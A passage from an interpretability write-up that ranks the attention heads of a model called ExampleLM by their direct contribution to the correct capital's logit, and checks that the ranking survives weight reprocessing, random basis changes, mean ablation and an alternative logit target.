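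> In ExampleLM (revision 3f2a), head 7.3 makes the largest direct contribution of any head to the correct capital's logit, relative to the logit of one incorrect capital. We averaged over 200 prompts such as "The capital of France is", with "Paris" and "Rome" as the two answers. Using version 1.4 of our software, we absorbed the LayerNorm gains and biases into the next matrices, centred the writing weights, and moved all value biases into the layers' output biases. We froze the final normalization divisor at its value for each prompt. We scored each head's whole output against a baseline of zero, so the scores don't depend on the stream's axes. We used no learned features. We then made 20 copies of the model by randomly changing the basis inside every head, rotating the residual stream in ways that LayerNorm allows, and moving value biases between the heads and the layers. In float32, no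 logit changed by more than 0.00003. Head 7.3 came first in all 20 copies with this processing, but in only six when we left the value biases where each copy stored them. In the original model, head 7.3 scored 2.1 and head 9.1 came second with 1.4. The same two heads led when we left the original value biases in the heads (2.3 and 1.9) and when we differentiated through the divisor (1.7 and 1.2). They also led when we replaced each head's output with its average over the prompts, recomputed everything after it, and measured the fall in the logit difference (1.2 and 0.8). With the centred logit as the target, head 10.6 scored 2.2 and head 7.3 scored 1.8, so head 10.6 contributes more to raising the correct capital above the average token. We did not test other tasks, so we don't claim that head 7.3 is specific to capitals.
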